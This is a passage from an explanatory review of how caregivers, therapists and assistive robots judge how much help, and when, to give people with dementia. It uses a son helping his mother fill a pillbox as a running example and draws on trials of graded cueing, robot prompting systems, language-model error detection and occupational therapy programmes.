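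The randomised trial REDALI-DEM compared the two approaches on everyday tasks. People with mild to moderate dementia at seven centres practised two daily living tasks, either by errorless learning or by ordinary trial and error (Voigt-Radloff, Leonhart and colleagues, 2011, *Study protocol of the multi-site randomised controlled REDALI-DEM trial*). The main comparison came six weeks after the training ended. *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues, 2017) reported that both groups had improved at their tasks and that errorless learning had no advantage.

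That result weakens the case for preventing every mistake, at least in mild to moderate dementia. The son can therefore decide whether to start with less help or more based on how much harm a mistake would do. At the pillbox he can start with little help, because he checks the box before his mother takes anything from it. If a mistake upsets her so much that she gives up for the day, he has a good reason to start with more.

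Sometimes a caregiver has no time to start with minimal help. *When minimal assistance is not enough* (Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues, 2026) analysed videos of 40 older adults dressing to go out, walking to a shop, buying food and cooking a meal. Nineteen had Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, and the other 21 had no diagnosis. Occupational therapists went with them and gave as little spoken help as they could, making it more explicit as needed. Twenty-eight people made at least one critical error, such as crossing a road without looking. With 13 people, minimal help stopped being enough, and the therapist had to step in much more directly.

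Six of those 13 had no diagnosis, so a caregiver can't assume that hints will always be enough for someone without one. If the mother is about to swallow a double dose, her son should stop her hand and save "What comes next?" for another time.

After increasing help, the helper can reduce it again. In *Providing Verbal Assistance When Assessing Individuals Living with a Traumatic Brain Injury*, three occupational therapists explained that after a prompt had worked, they tended to respond to the next difficulty with a less explicit prompt, to give the client back some control. For example, a son who has just had to point to Wednesday could go back to asking a question for Thursday.

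Occupational therapists call giving the least help that works *graded cueing*. In *Toward Encouraging User Autonomy in Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction*, Greczek and Matarić programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to do this. The robot used the person's past performance to choose the first prompt from a list of four, and if that failed, it gave the next more specific one. If the most specific prompt also failed, the robot moved on to a different exercise, which is not an option with the pillbox.

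They tested it with 12 children with autism, aged seven to ten, who copied the robot's arm positions in five ten-minute sessions. Six children received graded cueing and six received the most specific feedback every time. The graded group held steady or improved slightly, while the others held steady or got slightly worse, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers also saw two incidents of frustration with graded cueing and four without it. Greczek and Matarić conclude that holding back help caused no loss of ability, but a study of 12 children is too small to establish that. It is also weak evidence about an old woman who is trying to keep a skill, because these children were learning one.

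### A formula for the right amount

Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, tried to reduce the choice of level to arithmetic. (Jason Wilson, a computer scientist, is not the Wilson who interviewed men with dementia in Ireland.) Their robot would first estimate how much help the person needs, from her progress, the time since she last made any, and signals such as a puzzled look. The designers would give every action available to the robot a level from the PASS, on the same scale as need. The robot would then choose the action whose level is closest to the need:

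choose the action *a* that minimises |need − assistance(*a*)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between need and assistance counts, not its direction. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen left them out when they printed this rule. Without the bars, the rule would always select the most help possible, because that minimizes need minus assistance. Their wording and next formula make clear that they meant the closest match.

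In their example, a person misplaces a pill for the first time. The robot estimates the person's need for help at 2 and responds with level 2 help, saying, "I think you made a mistake." If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, the robot raises its estimate to 3 and suggests moving the blue pill on Tuesday.

They also proposed a way for the robot to monitor its effect on the person's autonomy:

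autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c

Here *c* is a constant, the greatest possible distance between the estimated need and the level of help. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen do not give it a number. If both scales run from 0, for no help, to level 9 of the PASS, then *c* is 9. Suppose the mother, stuck at Wednesday, needs an instruction, which is level 3:

| Help she gets | Calculation | Autonomy |
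|---|---|---|
| Level 3, an instruction (matched) | (9 − 0) / 9 | 1.00 |
| Level 1, encouragement (too little) | (9 − 2) / 9 | 0.78 |
| Level 5, rearranging the box (too much) | (9 − 2) / 9 | 0.78 |
| Level 9, her son does it (far too much) | (9 − 6) / 9 | 0.33 |

The formula penalises too little and too much help equally. Too little help can indeed reduce autonomy, as too much can, because a person who has no idea what to do next has little control over her own life. But the harm from too little help is visible the same morning, while the harm from rearranging the box appears only if her son does it every week.

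The arithmetic also treats the levels as evenly spaced, although the step from holding up her forearm to filling the box for her seems much larger than the step from encouragement to a hint. The score depends on the length of the scale too. For a robot that can offer only levels 0 to 4, *c* would be 4, and a mismatch of two levels would give 0.50 instead of 0.78. If someone's need is in the middle of the nine-level scale, the score can never fall below 0.44, even if her son takes over everything.

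A more serious problem is that "need" is the robot's own estimate. If the mother is thinking and needs nothing, but the robot estimates a need of 3 and gives her an instruction, the formula still returns a perfect 1.00. A high score therefore shows that the robot acted on its estimate, but not that it preserved her autonomy.

The formula also ignores what she wants. On the evening when she tells her son "You do it this week, I'm tired", he gives level 9 help although she still needs only level 3, so her autonomy score is 0.33. Collopy would see no loss of autonomy, because she delegated the task. Conversely, a woman who has asked everyone to be quiet and let her struggle scores 1.00 when she gets an instruction that exactly matches her need, even though she asked not to be given one.

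Weights could deal with part of this. The formula would then separate the two kinds of error:

autonomy = 1 − (*o* × excess help + *u* × missing help) / c

The weights *o*, for overhelping, and *u*, for underhelping, lie between 0 and 1. Setting both to 1 gives the original formula. For a step that the mother wants to keep, such as reading the label, the family could leave *o* at 1 and lower *u* to 0.5, so that helping too much is penalized twice as heavily as helping too little. For the blood thinner, they could do the reverse.

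The weights matter when her need is uncertain. If her need were known exactly and the robot had an action at every level, it could match her need with no penalty, whatever the weights. Suppose she has stopped at Wednesday and is equally likely to be thinking (need 0) or lost (need 3). With equal weights, silence and an instruction have the same expected penalty, 1.5 levels each. With *o* at 1 and *u* at 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.75 for silence and 1.5 for an instruction, so the robot should keep quiet. If the weights are swapped, it should give the instruction.

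Weights can't represent a request, though, so the robot would have to replace need with the level of help she has asked for. If she has asked her son to open the bottle, the target for that step is 9, and he scores 1.00 for opening it. She and her son would still have to choose the weights and targets for each step themselves, and the therapist's list of abilities, wishes and risks gives them most of the information they need.

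Wilson's later papers recognise several of these gaps. In *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots*, Wilson, Kim and colleagues (2019) present the central claim, that people feel more autonomous when help matches need, as a hypothesis still to be tested. They were developing a 94-item questionnaire to test it, because existing ones measured how autonomous people are in general, not how they feel just after being helped. In *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, Wilson (2022) adds the person's preferences as constraints on what the robot may suggest. He also points out that a robot that perfectly outlines every correct step leaves its user with few choices. He still lists the lack of a way to measure a robot's effect on autonomy as a major gap.

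### Students sorting pills with a robot

The nearest thing to a test of these ideas is a study of a robot that helps people sort medication. In *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018) built two versions of the robot and tried them with 31 university students. The team included Scheutz, who later co-wrote the proposal for assistance-giving protocols. The robot used a decision tree rather than the formula. The tree was a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about the pills on a grid with seven days and four times of day.

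The robot could speak and point but not touch the pills or the person, so the researchers used only levels 1 to 4. They added a level 0, at which it nodded, blinked or said "Good", because people could not otherwise tell whether it was working. After a single recent mistake, it might ask, "Did you mean to do that?" After more errors, it repeated the instruction or pointed to the misplaced pill. When it had no stronger help to offer, it said, "You seem to be having great difficulty. Take your time and think carefully," which is poor help for someone with dementia, who may already be thinking as carefully as she can.

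In *Designing a Social Robot to Assist in Medication Sorting*, Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz reported a test of the first version with 11 students, who sorted sweets instead of pills. The task was too easy to produce real mistakes, so the researchers asked the students to misplace some sweets and occasionally pause for more than three seconds. All the students finished, and on a five-point scale their average ratings were 4.27 for feeling in control and 4.91 for feeling responsible for the task. These ratings are the closest the project came to measuring autonomy, but they are hard to interpret because healthy students who make mistakes on request have little reason to feel out of control, and three of the 11 had helped to analyse the task beforehand.

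The researchers made the task harder in the second version. The students had to fit two medicines around a schedule they could not write down, and one label allowed no more than two pills every other day. The team randomly assigned 20 students to a physical Nao robot or to a nearly identical one on a screen. Technical failures stopped four students from finishing, leaving eight in each group. The groups did not differ significantly on any question or in how long they took. Students rated the robot's supportive assistance significantly lower than in the first version, perhaps because the task was harder.

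Wilson and colleagues compared a physical robot with a virtual one, but they did not have either deliberately help too much or too little, so they could not test whether matching help to need protects autonomy. The study showed how quickly graded assistance becomes complicated. The researchers built the first decision tree by hand, and found it time-consuming even with only 39 points. For the second version, they used a program to generate a tree of 2,097 points, which still covered only two medicines.

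### Pepper and the missing pill bottle

A newer system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to talk people through the task. Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (*Assist-As-Needed*, 2025) programmed Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, to help people with dementia find and take their medication. The robot has three levels of assistance. It can give a spoken reminder, speak and gesture, or lead the person to the medicine and explain each step while pointing.

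The researchers tested it with 12 healthy adults in a university laboratory. Nine were aged 20 to 30, and half of the 12 said they were familiar with dementia care. Each person had to find an empty pill bottle in a cluttered room and open it. The first time, they searched by themselves but could ask the robot for brief spoken advice. After a 15-minute break, the bottle was in a new place, and the robot led them to it and pointed.

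| Measure | Spoken advice only | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | No score reported | No score reported |
| Perceived workload, 0 to 100 | 20.24 | 13.89 |
| Average time to find the bottle | 91.8 seconds | 29.7 seconds |
| Exchanges with the robot | 3 | 5.5 |
| Perceived autonomy | No score reported | No score reported |

Gangaraju and colleagues had planned to assess task completion, perceived autonomy and workload, but results are missing for the first two, which matter most here. They note that workload scores were so low in both conditions that a real difference would have been hard to detect. All participants had done the search once before the robot guided them, so practice may have contributed to the faster times.

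The comparison found that people find a bottle faster when a robot takes them to it. The researchers read the results as support for moving from minimal to fuller help as the person needs it, but the robot gave a fixed level of help in each condition and did not adjust to anyone. The middle level, speech with gestures, was not tested.

Overhelping can also make a task faster and easier. The woman who took over the cooking because it was quicker than supervising her husband would have scored well on both time and workload, and so would a son who filled the whole pillbox himself. Gangaraju and colleagues take the extra exchanges with the robot as a sign of engagement, but these may partly reflect the procedure, since the guided version asked people to press one button to start the walk and another to talk at the end.

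Nobody in either robot study was handling their own medication, and no relatives were present. A student can dismiss a robot's question, "Did you mean to do that?", but a mother who hears it in front of her son may look up to see whether he noticed. He may then reach for the medication bottle.

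## Deciding when to step in

Even a well-chosen prompt can come at the wrong moment. When the mother stops with a pill in her hand, she may be working out which day comes next, the radio may have distracted her, or she may be stuck. If she is thinking, a question from her son will interrupt her. If the radio has distracted her, he only has to turn it down. She needs his help with the pillbox only if she is stuck.

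### Signals that someone is stuck

Time is the easiest signal to measure. Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019), in *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, explain that the pill-sorting robot from the student tests treated four seconds without a change on the sorting grid as a hesitation, which it counted as an error. But anyone can spend four seconds reading a label, and a person slowed by Parkinson's disease may need that long to pick up a tablet. A longer limit would suit them better, but it would be dangerous if they were lifting the wrong tablet to their mouth.

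An error is stronger evidence than a pause, but it comes late and can be hard to recognise. If the mother skips Thursday, she may mean to come back to it. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well software notices mistakes in household tasks, therefore counts a missing step as an omission only once the person declares the task finished. An unusual way of working can also look like an error. One program in the test compared people's actions with an efficient plan and raised an alarm in 62% of the tasks in which nothing had gone wrong.

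The mother might also look up at her son. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, warn that the same eye movements can reflect confusion, checking, curiosity, familiarity or planning. They gave 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 44 eye-tracking glasses to wear while reading, and had a language model infer from their gaze where each reader had struggled. Readers found these inferences more accurate than ones based on the text alone, and they remembered more after talking to an assistant that used the gaze data. To avoid interrupting them, the researchers had the assistant speak only after they had finished the passage, so the study did not test whether gaze can show when to help.

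A spoken request is much clearer, but Wilson notes that people may be too shy to ask, or unsure whether they are allowed to. His scale of need has five states: absorbed in the task, hesitating, checking one's work, looking for information alone, and asking somebody else. If the mother turns the bottle round to reread the label, she is looking for information alone and may be about to find it. If she says "Where was I?", she could be asking her son or herself.

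Frustration often shows in the face, but Parkinson's disease can stop feelings from showing there, a symptom called facial masking. Masking does not reduce what people feel, according to *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*. In an experiment described in *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, patients watching funny videos looked less amused than healthy people but reported similar amusement. A caregiver could therefore miss real frustration. He could also see trouble that isn't there, because other people, including clinicians, tend to read a masked face as depressed, apathetic or bored (*Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson’s disease*), and sometimes as a sign of cognitive impairment (*Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson’s disease*). *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson’s and Alzheimer’s disease*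 discusses reduced expression in Alzheimer's disease too, so the problem may extend to many people with dementia.

Reneau and Wilson (2020), in *Supporting User Autonomy with Multimodal Fusion*, measured how well some of these signals work, using 16 recordings of people sorting pills with the robot. Three annotators voted on when each person seemed to need help. The researchers then compared four simple detectors with those votes. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that were right, and recall is the share of the moments of need that it found.

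| Signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress in the task | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Looking at the robot | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Glancing between robot and task | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Words that suggest a need for help | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The word detector found only one in 25 moments of need, and almost half its alarms were wrong. Combining all four signals with a record of the preceding events worked much better, scoring 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances precision and recall, against 0.52 for task progress alone. The combination would probably score lower for a new user, because the researchers trained and tested it on moments from the same recordings, and neighbouring moments shared most of their history. The annotators also judged need from the outside, as the son has to.

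### A threshold for stepping in

Since no signal is conclusive, the son has to act on a probability. The following rule is an original illustration based on ordinary decision theory and does not come from any of these studies.

Let *p* be the chance that his mother is stuck. Let *M* be the cost of not helping if she is, and *N* the cost of needless help if she isn't. If he waits, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If he steps in, it is (1 − *p*) × *N*. He should therefore step in when

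p × M > (1 − p) × N

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pM* > *N* − *pN*. Adding *pN* to both sides gives *p*(*M* + *N*) > *N*, so the threshold is

p > N / (M + N)

Suppose that needless help costs 3 units, because it takes a step away from her and tells her that he doubts her. The other numbers in this table are equally invented:

| Situation | Cost of not helping (*M*) | Cost of needless help (*N*) | Step in if *p* is above |
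|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong pill goes into the box, and he will check the box before she takes anything | 1 | 3 | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| A wrong pill is about to go into her mouth | 97 | 3 | 3 / 100 = 3% |

If a caregiver thinks there is a 40% chance that the woman he looks after has picked the wrong tablet, he should keep quiet while she fills her pillbox but stop her hand if she is about to swallow the tablet.

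A frightened relative pictures the swallowed double dose at every pause. He puts the harm of waiting at 97 even when the box is open on the table and nobody is about to take anything, so his threshold is 3% and almost any hesitation is enough for him to step in. If he also sees no harm in helping, *N* is zero, the threshold drops to zero, and he will step in whenever there is any chance that she is stuck. His reasoning is sound, but it starts from estimates of harm that don't fit the situation, so telling him to be patient is unlikely to help much.

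A later check that he trusts could help more, because it reduces the actual harm from waiting. The 75% in the table assumes that his check catches every mistake. If it catches nine in ten, those nine do 1 unit of harm each and the tenth does 97, so the average is 10.6 and the threshold falls to 22%. If it catches 99 in 100, the threshold is about 60%. Comparing the box carefully with the pharmacist's list on Sunday therefore gives his mother more time to think while she fills it.

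Waiting also gives him information. Suppose he first believes that she is equally likely to be thinking or stuck. When she is thinking, she carries on within ten seconds four times out of five, and when she is stuck, she never does. After ten seconds of silence, the chance that she is stuck has risen to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. That is above 75%, so he should say something. If she carried on within ten seconds only half the time when thinking, the same silence would raise the chance to just 67%, and he should wait longer.

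What he says matters too, since a hint does less harm than taking over if she didn't need help. If a needless "What comes next?" does 1 unit of harm, compared with 3 for needlessly taking over, the threshold for asking it is 50%. He can therefore reasonably ask well before he could justify taking the bottle.

The rule leaves out any harm from help she did need, and it doesn't determine the costs. These depend partly on how much she minds being interrupted, which she knows better than he does. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users and caregivers help set the alarm thresholds of such systems instead of leaving this to a benchmark score.

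### COACH, a handwashing prompter from 2008

Engineers in Toronto tried to automate the decision to step in. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of a device that prompted people at a sink without anyone pressing a button.

COACH used a camera to track the person's hands and the towel by colour. From their positions, the software estimated which of five steps the person had completed: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. It assigned a probability to each possibility, because a hand on the tap doesn't prove that the water is running. It also estimated the severity of the person's dementia and how responsive they were that day, which the camera couldn't observe directly. A table prepared in advance gave the best action for each set of probabilities: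 keep watching, give a brief spoken prompt, give a more specific one, add a video or call the caregiver. Engineers call this kind of planning under uncertainty a partially observable Markov decision process.

Six residents of a care facility, aged 73 to 92, each washed their hands 40 times over eight weeks in a specially equipped washroom. They did ten sessions with a caregiver the researchers hired and ten with COACH, then repeated both. On average, the five residents with moderate dementia completed 4.4 of the five steps without the caregiver's help in the sessions without COACH, and 4.9 in the sessions with it. Interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session, which the paper gives as a 60% reduction in its summary and 66% in its results.

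Two of the five residents had managed nearly every step from the start, and most of the gain came from two others. The woman with severe dementia completed more steps with COACH (1.3 instead of 0.4) but still needed the caregiver about 15 times per session. Because the researchers counted a step as independent even if the person did it after a prompt from COACH, the trial could not show that residents needed less prompting overall, only that they relied less on a caregiver.

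COACH missed 11% of the residents' errors and gave a false alarm on 26% of the occasions when they were doing fine. Because people were doing fine most of the time, its 152 needless prompts slightly outnumbered its 147 correct ones. Most of the needless prompts told people to use soap, often when they had already finished. When someone dried their hands slowly, the software's estimate drifted back towards "not washed". The designers had added this drift so that the software could recover from its own mistakes.

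One woman would respond to these false alarms by asking what she had done, then telling the device to shut up. Residents who became confused or frustrated were less likely to finish the task, even if the next prompt was correct. Another woman consistently left out the soap and often answered the prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". The researchers recorded her as ignoring a correct prompt, but she had understood it and refused.

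Mihailidis and colleagues think COACH's long wait before prompting may explain some of its success. Residents sometimes carried on correctly after a pause longer than most caregivers would tolerate. But COACH was also slow to respond when someone did the steps in the wrong order, and the person sometimes made several more mistakes before it prompted them. A single waiting time did not suit both situations. The team planned to start trials in people's homes in 2009.

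### A robot that gave too little help

The pill-sorting robot with the four-second limit made the opposite mistake. Wilson and colleagues tested it with students and then with ten people who had early-to-moderate Parkinson's disease. After practicing with a researcher, the participants with Parkinson's sorted two simulated medicines according to a written weekly schedule. They rated the experience 2.6 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the students. The researchers did not compare the groups statistically because the procedures differed slightly.

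Seven of the ten wanted more help. One said the robot had not told them enough when something was wrong. On average, they rated their feeling of responsibility for the task at 3.8 but their feeling of control over it at only 2.5, and they often didn't know how to do it.

The designers kept help to a minimum to protect autonomy. The robot estimated a person's need largely from the help it had already given, so someone who was lost from the start had to sit through vague prompts before getting more specific help. Students had rarely needed more than the vague prompts. In setting the threshold for helping, the designers treated needless help as the main danger, although missing help was at least as serious for these users.

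The robot didn't always detect when a person looked up from the grid, so a researcher in the next room stood by to enter the signal by hand, even though the robot was supposed to be fully autonomous. Technical failures kept two people from finishing. Some participants found the robot's speech too fast or unclear, and it did not repeat what it said.

The task did not match the participants' lives, because it required them to arrange pills around appointments, while most of them kept the same medication times whatever else was happening. The robot recognised only one sorting grid and two kinds of pill, and one participant pointed out that a change of prescription would make it obsolete. Eight of the ten participants mentioned phones, timers or other devices, often as a better alternative. Wilson and colleagues concluded that designers should involve the people who will use such a robot much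 earlier, and that the robot should ask each person about their needs and follow simple requests, such as repeating something.

### When people want an AI agent to speak up

How readily a device should intervene also depends on what the person wants, which may change as their memory gets worse. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed illustrated stories to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and to nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a relative who cared for them. In one story, an AI agent tells a man that he has repeated a step in a recipe. In another, it locks the front door when a man who has wandered before tries to leave.

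Many of the healthy participants wanted an agent to stay in the background and do only what they told it to. Several resisted having one at all, and many worried that accepting such help would make them more likely to develop dementia. People with memory problems were more willing to be interrupted. A 64-year-old woman who had once run her coffee machine without the pot said she wouldn't mind an agent interrupting to point out a mistake like that. Some wanted it to take part in family discussions and speak up for their wishes when they no longer could. But they also feared it would "rat you out" to their children, for example about their driving.

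The caregivers wanted the final say and did not want a constant stream of alerts. One wife said alerts about her husband's driving would stress her, but that she didn't want him to hurt himself or anybody else.

These answers suggest that people may become more willing to be interrupted as they notice more of their own lapses, so a family should ask about this again from time to time. However, the comparison between the groups is imperfect, because seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems in a questionnaire and only one person in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The groups also saw different versions of the stories, with healthy characters for the healthy participants and forgetful ones for the pairs. Interruptions in a story are also easier to welcome than real ones, and nobody used a working agent.

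### What current models can detect

Current vision and language models can interpret far more than hands and a towel, but they still raise many false alarms. In a 2026 test, Wang and colleagues generated written lists of the actions in household tasks, with mistakes modelled on those of people with dementia, stroke or brain injury. The researchers had language models check each list one action at a time for whether a mistake had just occurred. For comparison, people did the same for 60 tasks, half of which contained a mistake.

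| | First alarm at the right step, when there was a mistake | Alarm raised, when there was no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 73% | 17% |
| Larger language models, reasoning step by step | 42–50% | 30–77% |

The language models in the table were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. The researchers counted an alarm whenever a model put the chance of a mistake at 50% or more. That cut-off would suit a task where missing help and needless help do equal harm, and a different cut-off would have given different figures. The lists also contained no hesitation, fumbling or glances, so the test covered errors but not ambiguous pauses. In a real kitchen, software would first have to recognise each action from video.

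*DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 94 video clips from caregiver-training films, in which actors played the people with dementia. Video shows the order of events, which can change what a caregiver should do. If someone being dressed pushes the caregiver's hand away just after the caregiver grabbed their arm without warning, they were probably startled, and the caregiver should explain before touching them again. If they push the hand away for no visible reason, they may be in pain.

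The best model answered 85% of the questions correctly, but it did almost as well without seeing the clips, because general knowledge about dementia care was enough to answer many questions. On questions that depended on the order of events, the highest score was about 70%. Some inexpensive extra training raised one model's accuracy on such questions from 73% to 86% when tested on clips it had not trained on.

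None of these studies tested a system in a private home. COACH ran in a care-home washroom, the Parkinson's robot in a laboratory, and the 2026 tests used written lists, actors and healthy readers. The studies have not yet shown that a current model can distinguish, in everyday life at home, whether the person being cared for is thinking or stuck.

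## What happens when people train caregivers to help less

Occupational therapists were teaching family caregivers when to step in long before anyone tried to build software for it. Trials of their teaching show whether structuring a caregiver's help works at all, which Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz assume in their proposal. The trials also set a standard for robots. If a therapist who spends ten hours in a family's home can't change what the person being cared for manages to do, a robot giving the same lessons probably can't either. Where therapists do succeed, a robot has to do about as well, or slightly worse for much less money.

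Most of these programmes taught caregivers to arrange a task so that the person they cared for needed less help with it, and to supervise instead of taking over.

### A trainer's visit

In the 1990s, Laura Gitlin and colleagues tested a programme of this kind in the Philadelphia region. An occupational therapist made five 90-minute visits to each family over three months. On the first visit, the therapist asked the caregiver which parts of the day were hardest and which of those they wanted to work on. On the second, the therapist watched the caregiver deal with the problem or acted it out with them, and asked how they understood it.

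The therapist then suggested ways to simplify the surroundings, such as clearing away things the person didn't need, and ways to simplify the task, such as laying out clothes in the order they go on or giving instructions of only one or two steps. The caregiver practised until the next visit, when the therapist watched again and adjusted the advice. Therapists also worked on how caregivers interpreted the person's behaviour, because a son who thinks his mother stops at Wednesday out of laziness will probably nag her.

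A therapist might first watch a mother and son fill the mother's pillbox one Sunday morning, without interfering. She notices that eight bottles are on the table and that the son reaches for the box about three seconds after his mother stops. She moves all but one bottle to the sideboard. When the mother next hesitates, the therapist waits, then asks "Which day comes next?" and keeps her hands in her lap. When the son tries, he asks the same question but points to Wednesday. The therapist tells him he was pointing, which he hadn't realised.

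### A small gain in Philadelphia

In a trial published in 2001, Gitlin and colleagues randomly assigned 202 caregivers who lived with a relative with dementia to receive either the visits or usual care. Three months later, 171 were still taking part. The caregivers rated how much help their relative needed with nine instrumental activities, including taking medication, on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (total dependence). Need for help rose in both groups, but after adjustment for baseline scores, it ended 0.13 points lower in the families who had received visits.

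That difference is small and may be due to chance. It was the only significant result among nine outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. If the visits had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still have been a 37% chance of at least one significant result. Help with basic activities did not differ significantly, and neither did caregivers' confidence or distress. Women gained confidence in handling difficult behaviour while men lost about as much, and spouses became less upset, but the researchers had examined 27 subgroup effects. The control group lost 24 caregivers before the final interview, compared with seven in the other group.

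The result is harder to interpret because the rating scale measures how much help a person needs by how much help the caregiver reports giving. A son who learns to help less will report giving less help, even if his mother's abilities haven't changed. If he was helping more than she needed, that is a real improvement. But he also knows that a therapist visited five times to teach him to help less, and he may report what he thinks the therapist hopes to hear.

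### A very large gain in Nijmegen

Graff, Vernooij-Dassen and colleagues (2006), in *Community based occupational therapy for patients with dementia and their care givers*, reported a far bigger effect in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned 135 people with mild to moderate dementia, each with a caregiver, to ten one-hour sessions at home over five weeks or to a waiting list. In the first four sessions, a therapist interviewed and observed each pair, who chose activities they wanted to improve. In the other six, the person with dementia practised simpler ways of doing those activities, and the caregiver learnt to supervise and solve problems.

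A week after the last session, the results were as follows:

| Outcome | Who judged it | Therapy | Waiting list | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in daily tasks, −3 to 4 | An assessor who watched | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Need for help, 0 to 44 | The caregiver | 14.4 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| Caregiver's sense of competence, 27 to 135 | The caregiver | 104.6 | 88.4 | 1.2 |

An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. Graff and colleagues divided by the variation remaining after adjusting for age, mood, starting scores and other factors, which tends to give a higher figure. Dividing the unadjusted difference by the ordinary standard deviation gives about 1.3 for skill and 1.5 for need for help. These effects are still very large, and both improvements were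 undiminished seven weeks after the therapy ended.

The caregivers knew which group they were in, and those in the therapy group had just spent five weeks with a therapist whose job was partly to make them feel competent. Their own ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the observed skill score, because the assessors did not know a family's group in about 80% of cases. But one of the two assessors was Graff, who led the trial. Two therapists gave all the treatment, so the result might also depend heavily on those two people.

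Graff and colleagues think the gain lasted because caregivers had learnt to supervise. That is plausible, but the people with dementia had been practising too, and the trial could not show how much of the gain came from the caregivers.

### Attempts to repeat it

*Cross-national transfer of Community Occupational Therapy in Dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, 2011) describes a trial of the Dutch programme at seven German centres with 141 patients. Each family in the comparison group had a single visit of about an hour, in which a therapist went through a ten-page leaflet on living with dementia and talked about the family's own problems.

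Patients' daily functioning did not differ between the ten-session and one-session groups at any point over the following year. The caregivers again knew which treatment they had received, so the researchers also filmed patients doing a challenging everyday task. Two raters in the Netherlands, who did not know which group each patient was in, counted the steps done without error. Functioning held steady in both groups for 26 weeks, but without an untreated group, we cannot tell whether both treatments helped or the patients would have been stable anyway.

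The largest trial took place in England. Wenborn, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2021), in *Community Occupational Therapy for people with dementia and family carers (COTiD-UK)*, randomly assigned 468 pairs to usual local care or to ten hours of an adapted version of the programme over ten weeks. Thirty-two therapists took part. At 26 weeks, the groups' scores for daily activities differed by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval −0.81 to 1.51). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of about three points, so it was large enough to find the effect they were looking for. Caregivers' sense of competence did not improve either.

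The caregivers in England also rated the outcome and knew which group they were in. Knowing this normally makes a therapy look better than it is, so it doesn't easily explain why this one showed no benefit. But their ratings may have missed real gains, because caregivers often describe worse performance than a therapist sees.

The families who received the therapy set 920 goals and fully or partly achieved 91% of them. The comparison group set no goals, so nobody knows how many families would have achieved without a therapist. Many of the goals concerned hobbies, going out and seeing people, which a scale of everyday tasks barely covers.

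### Why the Dutch result did not travel

Voigt-Radloff, Graff and colleagues, in *Why did an effective Dutch complex psycho-social intervention for people with dementia*, compared the Dutch and German trials:

| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Waited | Had one visit |
| Therapists' earlier experience of the programme | 240 hours | None |
| Therapists' training for the trial | 80 hours | 40 hours |
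| Patients per therapist | 34 | 5 |
| Need for help with household tasks before therapy, 0 to 4 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| The same after therapy | 1.61 | 1.69 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Therapy brought the Dutch patients down to roughly the level of help that the German patients had needed from the start. This may be because the Dutch caregivers had taken over more tasks that the person could still do, and so had more to give back, but nobody tested that explanation. The English researchers suggest instead that usual care in their trial may already have included some of the same advice. English memory services were well established by then, whereas occupational therapy for people with dementia at home was still new in the Netherlands during the Dutch trial.

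The German therapists rated training the caregiver to instruct and interact with the person as free of problems in only 59% of cases, and training in problem-solving in 54%. One therapist wrote of two daughters who had "difficulty in just letting the mother [patient] simply do". Another described a man who fell back into old habits without noticing. Other caregivers missed sessions, were too exhausted to change anything, or wanted the therapist to take over the responsibility.

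There is only weak evidence that this caused the disappointing result. Patients whose treatment went smoothly improved barely more than the others. However, the therapists rated their own work, and 54 cases is a small sample for detecting such a link.

### The trials taken together

*Occupational therapy for people with dementia and their family carers* (Bennett, Laver and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of trials of therapy at home. The average effect was 0.61 across five trials that measured all daily activities together, but it fell to 0.36 without the trial by Graff and colleagues. The effect on instrumental activities alone was 0.22, which is mildly encouraging for tasks such as using a pillbox. There was no significant difference for basic activities.

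Even these smaller figures may be too high. Participants in every trial knew what treatment they were getting, and the review predates the English trial, which was larger than any it included. The main averages also leave out the German trial, because its comparison group had received some therapy. Graff, Gitlin and Voigt-Radloff helped write the review, which added expertise but limited its independence.

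The evidence on quality of life is also mixed. According to *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, four of 11 studies of occupational therapy reported a significant improvement.

### Confidence is not the same as better help

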